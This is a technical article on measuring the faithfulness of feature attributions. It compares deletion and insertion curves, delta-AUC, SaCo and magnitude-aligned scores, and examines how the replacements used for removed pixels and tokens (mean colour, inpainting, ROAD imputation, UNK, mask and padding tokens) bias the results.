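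With three or more interacting units, delta-AUC no longer matches Shapley values. The Shapley value shares the joint effect equally among all the members, while delta-AUC counts only the positions of the first and last members in the ranking. Suppose three tokens are worth 3 together and nothing separately, and a fourth is worth 0.9 alone. Each of the three has a Shapley value of 1, so the Shapley ranking puts the fourth token last, which gives a delta-AUC of 0.075. Moving the fourth token up to second place triples delta-AUC to 0.225. Neither ranking is wrong, because Shapley values and delta-AUC divide the same joint effect by different rules.

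How much the second curve adds in practice depends on the model and the replacement values. Hama and colleagues trained a network to predict the invariant mass of two electrons from 16 measurements of particle collisions recorded at CERN. They ranked the measurements by Shapley value for 2,000 collisions and computed both areas for each. In an additive model the two areas would always be equal, so their correlation would be 1. In this network the correlation was 0.82 when the replacement values came from a similar collision with a very different prediction, 0.59 when they were averages over the data, and −0.28 when they came from a random collision. The correlations were below 1 partly because invariant mass can't be negative and the network never predicted a negative one, so the MoRF curve had a lower limit but the LeRF curve had no upper limit.

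The LeRF curve can also separate methods that score almost the same on the MoRF curve. On a network that predicts house prices in Bangalore, the mean area on the MoRF side was 0.423 for Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, and 0.422 for integrated gradients. On the LeRF side, the means were 0.628 and 0.572, a gap about eight times its standard error.

### Why a random ranking scores zero

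Random rankings have an average delta-AUC of zero. A random shuffle is equally likely to produce a ranking or its reverse, and reversing a ranking swaps the two curves, which flips the sign of delta-AUC. This holds for any model, however its features interact, and even if the replacement for removed features makes the model behave strangely, provided both curves use the same replacement. Hama and colleagues prove the result from their general formula.

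A single curve has no such fixed reference point. In the example with four tokens, two of which matter, a random ranking has an expected MoRF area of 0.29 if the model needs both (AND) and 0.71 if either is enough (OR). A MoRF area of 0.375 is therefore worse than chance for the AND model and far better than chance for the OR model.

The CERN results with random collisions as the replacement show how misleading a positive score on one side can be. On the LeRF side, plain gradients scored 1.7 and random rankings scored 3.8. On the MoRF side, gradients scored −5.6 and random rankings −3.8. The two scores add up to −3.9 for gradients and almost exactly zero for random rankings, so the gradients were worse than random. The total for Kernel SHAP was 42.2.

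Random rankings score zero on average, but a single one can score far from zero. In the worked example, the scores of the 24 possible rankings of the four tokens have a standard deviation of about 3.0, and the best possible score is 5.0. A random control therefore needs to be averaged over many shuffles or many inputs.

An attribution with a delta-AUC of zero can still contain information. The ranking A, D, C, B correctly puts the strongest token first, but it puts B last, below the counter-evidence. These correct and incorrect placements cancel out, so its delta-AUC is (12 − 2 − 1 − 9) / 4 = 0.

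### Two requirements in one number

Delta-AUC is closely related to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two measures from *ERASER*. After $k$ steps, the MoRF curve has fallen by the comprehensiveness of the top $k$ units. After $n-k$ steps of the LeRF run only the top $k$ units are left, so the LeRF curve has fallen by their sufficiency. As long as all the measures remove units in the same way,

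$$\Delta\text{AUC} = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\bigl(\text{comprehensiveness}_k - \text{sufficiency}_k\bigr)$$

High comprehensiveness means that the model's output depends on the top-ranked units. Low sufficiency means that those units alone are enough to produce the output. An attribution can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. It proves the same for each of them paired with infidelity, which is the mean squared error when the attribution is used to predict how much the score will change under a set of perturbations. The proof uses a single model with four features. The intact input scores 20, and removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each feature alone scores 0.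 The table compares three attributions, with comprehensiveness and sufficiency computed on the top two features. The paper gives the values for the first three measures, and delta-AUC is computed from the same model scores.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Delta-AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 | 1.5 |
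| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 1.0 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 | 1.0 |

A different attribution scores best on each of the first three measures. The one with the highest delta-AUC is the worst of the three on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. It scores highest because delta-AUC also counts the top one and the top three features, and removing its top feature alone lowers the model's output by 12, compared with 3 or 2 for the others. The other two tie on delta-AUC, although one is better on sufficiency and the other on comprehensiveness.

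Delta-AUC averages comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two requirements that can disagree. It gives them equal weight at every number of units, and the idea of faithfulness gives no reason for that weighting. *Navigating Disagreement* argues that an attribution doesn't determine how it should be read. People can read it as a list of what the output depends on or as a list of what would be enough to produce it, and only the use it is put to can decide between these readings.

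The paper's own example is credit lending. Lenders in the United States must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley value. Suppose an applicant's short credit history and high credit utilisation raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The first two factors have Shapley values of 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet if the utilisation figure was a mistake, correcting it alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the factors on the notice.

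Delta-AUC favours the same order as the Shapley values here, as it must when features interact only in pairs. The Shapley order scores 0.875, while the order utilisation, delinquency, inquiries, history scores 0.125. The MoRF area alone favours the order with utilisation first, at 3.19 compared with 3.81 for the Shapley order (lower is better). For an applicant who wants to know what to fix, the MoRF curve is closer to the right test, and adding the LeRF curve makes the evaluation worse.

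Møller and colleagues point out that the insertion area is an average, over every $k$, of how well the top $k$ features reproduce the output. If the best set of each size contains the best smaller set, one ranking is the best at all sizes, and maximising the area finds it. In the credit example, the best pair to keep is the delinquency and the inquiries, worth 5.5, and the best three are history, utilisation and the delinquency, worth 7. The inquiries are in the best pair but not in the best three, so no ranking of the four factors can be best at both sizes.

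A number that reflects both kinds of error is a sensible choice for comparing attribution methods with no particular use in mind. But reporting the two areas next to it takes no extra work, and without them a reader can't tell which kind of error an attribution made.

### Only the order counts

The formula for delta-AUC includes the model's contributions, but the attribution's scores only determine the order of removal. If the four tokens get scores of 4, 3.9, 3.8 and 3.7, delta-AUC is still a perfect 5.0, even though this attribution treats all four as almost equally important and counts D as evidence for the output when it is evidence against. Infidelity reflects these errors. If the perturbations remove one token at a time, it is 0 for the correct scores and 10.3 for these.

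This may not matter to someone who only wants the ten most relevant words, but it matters a great deal if a heatmap's colours are meant to show that one region counted twice as much as another.

Two groups have proposed measures that use the scores themselves. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo). SaCo sorts the pixels by score, divides them into equal groups (usually ten) and totals the scores in each. It then replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value, restoring each group before replacing the next, and records how far the predicted class's probability drops. It compares every pair of groups. If the higher-scoring group caused at least as large a drop as the other, SaCo adds the difference between their total scores to a running sum. Otherwise it subtracts the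 difference. Dividing the running sum by the sum of all the differences gives a result between −1 and 1.

SaCo penalizes a wrong ordering more when the scores are further apart. Suppose an attribution of the four tokens wrongly ranks B above A. With scores of 4 for B, 3 for A, 1 for C and −2 for D, SaCo is 0.9. Raising B's score to 10 lowers SaCo to 0.63, while delta-AUC is 4.5 in both cases.

Wu and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on three image datasets and three vision transformers. Random attributions scored close to zero on SaCo, but they sometimes beat established methods on the older removal measures. For one photograph of a bird, replacing the top 30% of the pixels lowered the probability by more than 0.9, whether the ranking came from an established method or was random. Integrated gradients did best on the measures that remove the most relevant pixels first and worst on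 the one that removes the least relevant first.

They take these results as evidence against removing pixels cumulatively. But the older measures they tested all use a single curve, not the difference between two. If a network fails after any 30% of the pixels are removed, a random ranking will make the LeRF curve drop as early as the MoRF curve, and delta-AUC will still average zero. The reversal for integrated gradients could not happen in an additive model, so it may indicate strong interactions, such as pixels that are necessary but not sufficient for the network to recognise the object.

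Like leave-one-out, SaCo has trouble with duplicated evidence, because it removes only one group at a time. In the film review, every drop is zero and SaCo counts ties as correct, so even a random attribution gets a perfect 1. SaCo also gives 1 to the scores 4, 3.9, 3.8 and 3.7, because the size of the scores matters only when some pair is in the wrong order.

A method's rank also depends on the number of groups. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ATTCAT came sixth of ten methods with five groups and second with twenty. SaCo's rank correlation with the older measures was only about 0.2, compared with 0.48 among the older measures. Wu and colleagues conclude that SaCo captures something the older measures don't, but noise would also lower the correlation.

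Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, keep the cumulative curves and add a penalty. They first prove that adding the same constant to every score leaves the existing insertion and deletion results unchanged, because the order is the same. (SaCo doesn't change either, since it uses only differences.) During an insertion test, their measure, Magnitude Aligned Scoring, tracks both the model's response, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and never fall, and the share of the attribution's total magnitude in the pixels restored so far. They subtract the area between these two curves from the area under the response curve. For deletion they add that area, since a low score is good there.

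For one photograph of a warplane, a variant of integrated gradients had an insertion area of 0.992, and guided backpropagation, another gradient method, had 0.975. The integrated gradients heatmap had faint scores scattered all over the background, and its penalty was 0.183, compared with 0.067 for the cleaner guided backpropagation map. Subtracting the penalties gave final scores of 0.809 and 0.908, which put guided backpropagation ahead.

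The penalty requires the scores to add up in the same way as the model's response, which is impossible when evidence is duplicated. In the film review, restoring "superb" brings back the whole response at once. An attribution that splits the credit equally between "superb" and "brilliant" is penalized, because "superb" accounts for only half of its magnitude. An attribution that gives all the credit to "superb" is not penalized, although the two words have the same effect on the model.

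Walker and colleagues also checked how consistently each measure orders three attributions across 5,000 images, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time. The results for ImageNet were:

| Measure | ResNet-101 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.479 | 0.128 |
| Deletion | 0.378 | 0.330 |
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.657 | 0.448 |
| The same difference with the magnitude penalty | 0.715 | 0.650 |

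On both networks, insertion minus deletion, using the two replacements from *RISE*, was more consistent than either test alone, and adding the penalty made it more consistent still. On a second collection, of aerial scenes, all these figures were lower, and for ResNet-101, deletion alone (0.181) was more consistent than the difference (0.071).

Consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because a measure that always ranked the less cluttered heatmap higher would get a perfect 1 here without running the network. Walker and colleagues also chose attributions with large visual differences for this test. They treat the faint background scores as noise, but a faithfulness test is supposed to determine whether the network uses those pixels.

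## How does the replacement for removed pixels change the result?

No replacement is neutral, and the choice can change delta-AUC fourfold while the model and the attribution stay the same.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reports removal tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The tests used a ResNet-18 that classifies 84.5% of the intact test images correctly, and they measured accuracy over the whole test set instead of a model score for each image. Every row below uses the same network and the same ranking, from a version of integrated gradients that averages over noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad). The last column is a trapezoid-rule estimate from the published accuracies.

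| Replacement | Top 10% replaced | Top 50% replaced | Bottom 10% replaced | Bottom 50% replaced | Delta-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 44.1% | 14.7% | 74.3% | 57.6% | 0.36 |
| Interpolation from neighbours | 67.7% | 45.6% | 82.2% | 81.0% | 0.28 |
| Generative network | 74.5% | 66.6% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 0.09 |

Replacing the least relevant tenth of the pixels with the mean colour lowers accuracy by ten points, while filling them in from their neighbours lowers it by only two. Interpolation uses only the remaining pixels, so it can't restore information that the mean-colour image lacks. The other eight points must therefore come from how the network handles the mean-colour fill. By the same reasoning, missing information doesn't explain about 24 of the 40 points that the network loses when the most relevant tenth is replaced with the mean colour.

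Replacing removed pixels with the mean colour lowers the LeRF curve the most, although that curve should stay high, and also gives the largest delta-AUC. A large delta-AUC is therefore not evidence that the replacement was a good one.

### What each replacement leaves in the picture

- **Black or mean colour.** Besides doing little to hide things of a similar colour, a large flat patch can preserve the outline of whatever it covers, as Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*. Its edges also add sharp contrasts. (Software often rescales images so that the mean colour is zero, so "zero" in a paper can mean grey and not black.)
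- **Noise.** Random values seldom match the original pixels, and they destroy the content of large regions more reliably. They also add even more fine-grained contrast than a flat colour.
- **Blur.** Blurring adds few sharp edges, but the rough shapes and colours survive.
- **A patch from another photograph.** The texture is natural, but there is a seam around it, and the patch may contain an object that the model recognises.
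- **Interpolation from neighbours.** The surrounding colours continue into the gap, with little visible edge. A large gap becomes a smooth smear. An isolated missing pixel comes back almost unchanged, because adjacent pixels are so alike (their correlation on CIFAR-10 is 0.89).
- **Generative inpainting.** A generative model paints something plausible into the gap. In Rong and colleagues' experiments such a model gave a dog new patterns on its body, and it produced artefacts when 90% of the picture was missing.

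Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) raise three objections to inpainting in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*. It takes a lot of computation, the resulting picture may be unlike the training data even if it looks realistic to people, and painting in new features may not count as removing the old ones. If the inpainting model paints a removed dog back in, the classifier's score stays high however important the dog was. These objections apply equally to diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise from it step by step. The last objection becomes more serious as inpainting improves, because a better model is more likely to guess correctly what was there.

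### Edges and holes

A picture full of black specks is out of distribution, meaning unlike the intact photographs the network was trained on. The network's output for such a picture may have little to do with the evidence that remains, and may not even drop. Qiu and colleagues cite studies in which a classifier of handwritten digits classified an image of pure noise with 91% confidence.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, measured the effect with random masks. They ran VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on the ImageNet validation images. They replaced the most relevant pixels first, with zeros in some runs and noise in others, and tracked the score for the correct class. For comparison, they replaced pixels in random order, which should make the score fall most slowly.

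Early in the run, removing random pixels lowered the score faster than removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, and this advantage faded only as more pixels were removed. Grad-CAM computes its scores on the coarse grid of a late layer and enlarges them to the size of the picture, so its top pixels form smooth blobs, while random pixels are scattered. Among the six attribution methods tested, the three that scatter their top pixels (guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and plain gradients) always beat the three that keep them together.

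Scattered pixels might matter more to the network. To check, Wang and Wang took the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, out of 50,176 in each image, and replaced a random selection of them, so the replaced pixels were scattered but stayed inside Grad-CAM's region. For the same number of replaced pixels, this lowered the score more than following Grad-CAM's order or choosing pixels fully at random. According to Grad-CAM's ranking, it should have lowered the score less than following Grad-CAM's order, because the random selection left out some of the top pixels and included lower-ranked ones.

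The difference from Grad-CAM's own order was largest when about half of the chosen region had been removed, which is also when a random mask has the most borders between replaced and original pixels. The number of borders depends on the mask's layout. A square of 30 by 30 pixels has 120 pixel edges around it, but the same 900 pixels have 3,600 if they are scattered so that none touch.

Wang and Wang concede that they couldn't change how scattered the removed pixels were without also changing which pixels they removed, so their experiment doesn't measure how much of the fall in the MoRF curve comes from each. But it does show that when one method removes scattered pixels and another doesn't, a fast fall isn't enough to conclude that a method ranked the relevant pixels well.

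They measured only the MoRF order, where this damage counts in the attribution's favour, but in the LeRF order it counts against the attribution. The damage therefore raises an attribution's Delta-AUC if its highest-ranked pixels are scattered and its lowest-ranked ones lie together, as they would in a map that picks out fine lines on an object and gives low scores to a broad, plain background. It would lower the Delta-AUC of a map with the opposite arrangement.

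The damage may also depend on the kind of network. Vision transformers cut a picture into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each patch into a token. Replacing 1% of the pixels at random alters about 92% of the patches, even though the same number of pixels would fill only two. Removing scattered pixels therefore changes nearly all the tokens from the start, while removing a compact region leaves most of them unchanged.

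Gevaert and colleagues limit the problem by replacing at most 15% of the pixels, because the picture gets stranger as more of it disappears. This doesn't help with scatter, because scatter had its clearest effect near the start of removal in Wang and Wang's test.

Qiu and colleagues correct the output instead. They multiply the class probability by an "inlier score", which runs from 0 for a completely grey picture to 1 for the original, and they build this into three attribution methods. The correction is appropriate when the strangeness of the picture has made the probability too high. If the strangeness has already lowered the probability, as in the random-mask experiments, multiplying by the score lowers it further.

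### A replacement can resemble a class of its own

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that a network can respond to black squares scattered over a photograph as if they were a crossword puzzle. They blacked out random patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet pictures and classified the results with a ResNet-50. On intact pictures, its predictions were spread roughly evenly over the classes. When half of each picture was black, they were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black.

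Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. Unlike the general confusion that edges and holes cause, it favours particular classes, and it can lower the probability of the original class without changing that class's logit. Suppose the logit for "flatworm" is 5 and the only other class that matters, "crossword puzzle", has a logit of 0. The probability of "flatworm" is then 0.993. If the black squares raise the "crossword puzzle" logit to 7 and the "flatworm" logit stays at 5, the probability of "flatworm" drops to 0.12. The probability curve would fall sharply while the logit curve for "flatworm" stayed flat, so plotting both is a simple way to look for this bias.

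On the probability scale, the bias usually lowers both curves. It is easiest to see in the LeRF order. Even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first, the ResNet's predictions changed rapidly. Once a quarter of the image was gone, regardless of the removal order, its predictions were largely unrelated to the original class.

The MoRF curve falls too, but the fall no longer depends much on the ranking. Jain and colleagues showed this with LIME, which scores patches by perturbing the input. They removed the top-ranked patches from the ResNet's input using four rankings: the ResNet's own LIME explanation, that of a second ResNet trained from a different random start, that of a vision transformer, and a random order. All four changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate, so the test didn't separate the ResNet's own explanation from a random ranking.

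For a photograph of a crossword puzzle, the bias could instead keep the score high on both curves. The layout of the mask also matters, because scattered black squares may suggest a crossword where one large black area would not. Two attributions can therefore push the same network towards different wrong classes.

The replacement colour can even change the attribution being tested, if the attribution method also works by removing pixels. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations for the ResNet with each of eight replacement colours. The top-ranked patches for one colour agreed with those for another barely more often than randomly selected patches would.

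Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they can run on any subset of their tokens. Jain and colleagues dropped a patch's token instead of blacking out the patch. The small transformer they tested, ViT-S, mostly kept its original prediction with large parts of the picture missing. When the prediction did change, it was usually to a related class, such as sea slug for the flatworm. The test with four rankings now worked as it should. The transformer's predictions changed fastest when patches were removed in the order given by its own explanation, and next fastest with the explanation from a second transformer. The ResNet's explanation and the random ranking had little effect.

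This comparison changes both the network and the removal method, so it can't by itself show how much of the improvement comes from dropping tokens. Dropping tokens also doesn't hide the shape of the removed region, because each remaining token encodes its position in the picture and the missing positions can be inferred.

### The shape of the gap can give the class away

If you cut a bird out of a photograph along its outline and paint the gap grey, every pixel of the bird is gone but its silhouette remains. Rong and colleagues call this "class information leakage" and use information theory to work out when it affects a removal test.

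Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the list of which pixels the experimenter replaced) and $x'$ the edited picture. The mutual information $I(C;x')$ is the amount by which seeing the picture reduces the uncertainty about the class, in bits. A vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". The information that the picture and the mask carry together can be added up in two orders, starting with the mask or with the picture:

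$$I(C;M) + I(C;x'\mid M) = I(C;x') + I(C;M\mid x')$$

Rearranging gives

$$I(C;x') = \underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{pixels}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask}} - \underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

The left side determines, within limits, how accurately the best possible classifier could label the edited pictures. An experimenter wants to measure the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the edited picture. If the replacement has a recognisable colour, the mask is visible in the picture, so the mitigator is zero and all the information in the mask counts towards the result.

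Suppose a task has two equally common classes, object on the left and object on the right. A good attribution marks the object, and the experimenter replaces all of it, so no evidence remains and the pixel term is zero. The mask still identifies the class, which contributes 1 bit. With a grey filler, the mitigator is zero and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A classifier can then reach perfect accuracy by learning that a grey area on the left means the object was on the left. With a perfectly invisible filler, the mitigator is 1 bit, so the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

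Leakage raises accuracy on both curves. In the MoRF order, removing the object then barely lowers accuracy, which makes a good attribution look bad. Leakage also makes an attribution look better than it is in the LeRF order. Rong and colleagues imagine a map that removes pixels from the top of the picture down for one class and from the bottom up for the other. A classifier trained on the edited pictures would get a perfect LeRF result, although the map contains no information about which pixels matter.

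One experiment tested how much real masks reveal by training a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, with no pixel values. The network reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 85% for full images. A small network trained to spot replaced pixels was almost never wrong when the filler was the mean colour.

The argument is about what a classifier could learn from edited pictures, so it applies most directly to tests that retrain the network on them. Standard delta-AUC keeps the network fixed, so the network has had no chance to learn what the gaps mean. When the top tenth of the pixels in the SmoothGrad ranking were replaced with the mean colour, a retrained network still classified 74.9% of the images correctly, but the original network classified only 44.1% correctly. In the original network, the damage from the filler clearly outweighed any help from the shape of the gap.

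### Hiding the gap

Rong and colleagues' solution is a filler that is hard to spot, called noisy linear imputation. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side with it and 1/12 for each of the four at its corners. If the side neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the corner ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 0.5. When some of the neighbours are missing too, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They also add a little random noise to stop a network from learning to recognise exact averages. The removal test with this filler and no retraining is called ROAD, short for Remove and Debias.

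They judged the filler by whether attribution methods rank the same when the most relevant features are removed first (MoRF) as when the least relevant are removed first (LeRF). They compared eight methods: integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and three noise-averaged versions of each. The table gives the rank correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means they are identical. Food-101 contains larger photographs of dishes.

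| Data and network | Fixed colour | Noisy linear | Generative network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original network | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Food-101, original network | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |
| Food-101, retrained | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

On CIFAR-10, the MoRF and LeRF orders agree much better with noisy linear imputation than with a fixed colour. With retraining and a fixed colour, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients ranked last of the four methods in its family under MoRF and first under LeRF, the pattern that leakage should produce. With noisy linear imputation, it ranked first under both. Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage may cause much of the disagreement between the two orders.

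The rest of the table makes that hard to accept for a fixed network. On Food-101, noisy linear imputation lowered the agreement between the two orders from 0.32 to about zero. Rong and colleagues attribute this to the curves on Food-101, which often lie so close together that small differences can reorder the methods. The generative filler is a bigger problem. In their own tests, it hid the replaced pixels best of the three, so it should have produced the most agreement, but with the original networks it produced the least. Its artefacts may partly explain this.

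Agreement between the two orders is also an imperfect goal. Rong and colleagues say that a method may be particularly good at finding irrelevant pixels, in which case the orders ought to rank it differently. ROAD's filler is still a better default than a flat colour for small images, because it does much less damage to the LeRF curve. But in the MoRF order it favours compact attributions, whereas a flat colour favours scattered ones, because ROAD's filler nearly restores isolated pixels but can't restore the middle of a large gap.

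### Evidence from newer networks

In 2026, Møller and colleagues compared fillers on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network partly modeled on vision transformers. The table shows insertion area minus deletion area for three attribution methods, including Møller and colleagues' own, Ra-NEM. In each of the first three columns, both tests use the same filler. The last column follows *RISE*, with zeros for deletion and blur for insertion.

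| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur | Zero and blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.468 |

Møller and colleagues conclude that the scores depend on the filler but that the ranking appears stable. The ranking is stable in the first three columns, where RISE always beats integrated gradients, but the two methods swap places with the mixed pair, which the main results use. Integrated gradients scores 0.332 with the two fillers together, although neither gives it more than 0.191 alone, much as the gentler second replacement inflated the score in the four-token example. The comparison doesn't include a random ordering, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.332 an uninformative ranking would have scored.

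The reversal matters for how Møller and colleagues explain their vision transformer results. With the mixed pair of fillers, RISE beats integrated gradients on two older convolutional networks, by 0.568 to 0.397 on ResNet-50 and by 0.532 to 0.313 on VGG-16, but loses on a vision transformer by 0.336 to 0.456. They suggest that RISE's smooth, compact maps suit the older networks but not networks that process a picture in patches, among which they include ConvNeXt. Yet on ConvNeXt, RISE loses only when the fillers differ, so the fillers may explain the result better than the patches do. They didn't repeat the comparison with matching fillers on the transformer, so both explanations remain possible there.

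## What happens when removed words are replaced by an unknown token?

An experimenter can replace a pixel with neutral grey, but there is no equivalent neutral word. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training, and combines it with information about the token's position. To remove a token, the experimenter has to change its embedding, block the connections through which it affects other tokens, or shorten the text.

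| Method | What the model receives at that position | Do later tokens keep their positions? | Did training include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown token (UNK) | The embedding of UNK | Yes | Rarely or never in most current models |
| Mask token | The embedding of the mask token | Yes | Only in models trained to fill in masked words |
| Padding token | The embedding of the padding token | Usually | Mostly as filler that the model ignored |
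| Zero embedding | A vector of zeros | Yes | No |
| Attention mask | Nothing that other tokens can use | Yes | Mostly for padding at one end of a text |
| Cutting the token out | Nothing, and the text gets shorter | No | Yes, if the remaining text is still normal |
| Sampled text | Other real tokens | Yes, if the lengths match | Yes, if the result is fluent |

Cutting a token out leaves nothing in its place, but it also moves the remaining words closer together, which can create new evidence. Cutting five tokens out of "It is not long, and it is good" leaves "It is not good". With five placeholders in the gap, "not" and "good" stay as far apart as they were. Lan and colleagues avoided cutting for this reason, and because the shortened text would have to go through the tokenizer again, which can join leftover pieces of words into different tokens. But placeholders preserve the length of the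 text, so a classifier that relies on the length of a review can still do so after every word is gone.

A token whose embedding is replaced with zeros can still take attention away from other tokens. Suppose a token divides its attention among three earlier tokens in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, and we want to remove the first of the three. Blocking attention to it with an attention mask leaves the other two with 75% and 25%. If we replace its embedding with zeros instead, in a model like Llama, whose attention layers add no constants, it gets a raw attention score of zero. The softmax function, which turns raw scores into shares, converts that zero into a weight of 1 (because e⁰ = 1). If the original weights were 6, 3 and 1, they are now 1, 3 and 1. The empty position takes 20% of the attention and contributes nothing, so the other two tokens contribute only 80% as much as they would with the mask.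 From the second layer on, the position is no longer empty, because it has collected information from the tokens before it.

The attention mask avoids this if it applies while the model processes the prompt, not just while it generates the answer. Otherwise, the representations of later prompt tokens will already contain information from the hidden word.

### Where UNK comes from

UNK dates from models with whole-word vocabularies. Such a model might keep the 50,000 most frequent words and convert every other word in its training text into UNK. The token was therefore common, and its embedding came to represent "some rare word". Replacing "superb" with UNK gave these models an input similar to their training data, although UNK represented a rare word rather than a missing one.

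Current models split rare words into pieces, so they need UNK only for characters that their vocabulary lacks. Many don't need it at all, because their vocabulary includes all 256 possible values of a byte, and computers store every character as one or more bytes.

| Models | Is there an UNK token? | When does ordinary text produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Yes | For characters outside the vocabulary, such as many emoji |
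| T5 | Yes | For characters outside the vocabulary, including curly brackets |
| RoBERTa, Llama 2, Gemma | Yes | Practically never, because they can spell text in bytes |
| GPT-2, Llama 3, Qwen | No | Never |

The models in the third row have UNK in their vocabulary but were barely trained on it. Some models keep separate tables of input and output embeddings. In these models, an input embedding that is never used in training stays close to its random initial values or shrinks towards zero. Other models, including Gemma, use one table for both. Training changes UNK's embedding in these models because each step lowers the probability of tokens that didn't come next, but the models still aren't trained to process text that contains UNK.

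In the fourth row, the experimenter may get a different token without noticing. Hugging Face's widely used software returns the end-of-text token when a program requests GPT-2's unknown token. That token separated documents in GPT-2's training data, so twenty "unknown" words in a row would mark twenty document endings in the model's input.

*DLBacktrace* replaces removed words with an unknown-word token when it computes delta-AUC on text. According to the table above, this would disturb a model with a whole-word vocabulary mildly, disturb Gemma in a strange way, and be impossible with Llama 3. A delta-AUC "with UNK replacement" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also names the tokenizer.

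### A row of UNKs

Both curves end at the score of a text in which every removable token is UNK, and this score may not be neutral. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives this text a 0.7 probability of being positive. For a positive review that starts at 0.9, the curves run from 0.9 to 0.7. For a negative review that starts at 0.9, the model score is the probability of "negative", so the curves run from 0.9 to 0.3. If the curves stay between their endpoints, delta-AUC can't exceed 0.2 for the first review or 0.6 for the second. Every attribution method would then get a lower average on a test set with more positive reviews.

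The endpoint can also vary with length, because ten UNKs and three hundred UNKs are different inputs. Rescaling each curve between its endpoints puts the two reviews on the same scale, but the result is unstable when the range between the endpoints is small. One extra model run per text length is enough to find out which class the model assigns to a row of UNKs, and reporting that class in a paper helps readers judge how far the curves could move.

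### Mask tokens

BERT and its relatives were trained to predict masked tokens, so their mask token has a well-trained embedding. This makes it a better placeholder than UNK for these models, at least while few tokens have been removed. In BERT's original training, the mask token replaced about 12% of the tokens in a text. A removal curve passes that level early and continues to 100%.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, ran deletion tests on BERT models that classify transcripts of speech as coming from people with or without dementia. They masked the words that integrated gradients ranked as the strongest evidence for dementia and recorded how far the predicted probability of dementia fell. For a standard classifier, it fell by 0.026 with 5% masked, 0.014 with 20% and 0.007 with 50%. The drop shrank as more words were masked, although masking more of the supporting evidence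 should have increased it. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde warn that results at the higher levels, particularly 50%, may partly reflect how unusual heavily masked transcripts are.

Their main model, DAPF, did worse. The probability of dementia fell by 0.008 with 5% of the words masked and rose by 0.032 with 50% masked. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suspect this is because of how DAPF makes predictions. Its input ends with the words "Patient has diagnosis" and a mask token, which the model fills in with a word such as "healthy" or "dementia".

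This suggests that the replacement token may also have affected the result. DAPF was trained to predict the diagnosis at a mask token. If the deletion test hid words with the same token, the transcript would have been full of copies of the one symbol that has a special role in this model. A third model received the same prompt, including the mask token, but made its prediction elsewhere, and its deletion effects were positive at every level (0.030, 0.043 and 0.026). That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Repeating the test with a different placeholder would show whether the problem was the attributions or the choice of replacement.

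### Padding

Padding tokens fill up short texts so that all inputs in a batch have the same length. An attention mask normally hides them during training, so the model learns little about their embedding. If the experimenter replaces a word with padding and leaves the attention mask unchanged, the model processes an unfamiliar vector. If the software builds its attention mask from the padding tokens, the mask hides that position from the model. The description "we replaced the tokens with padding" could refer to either method.

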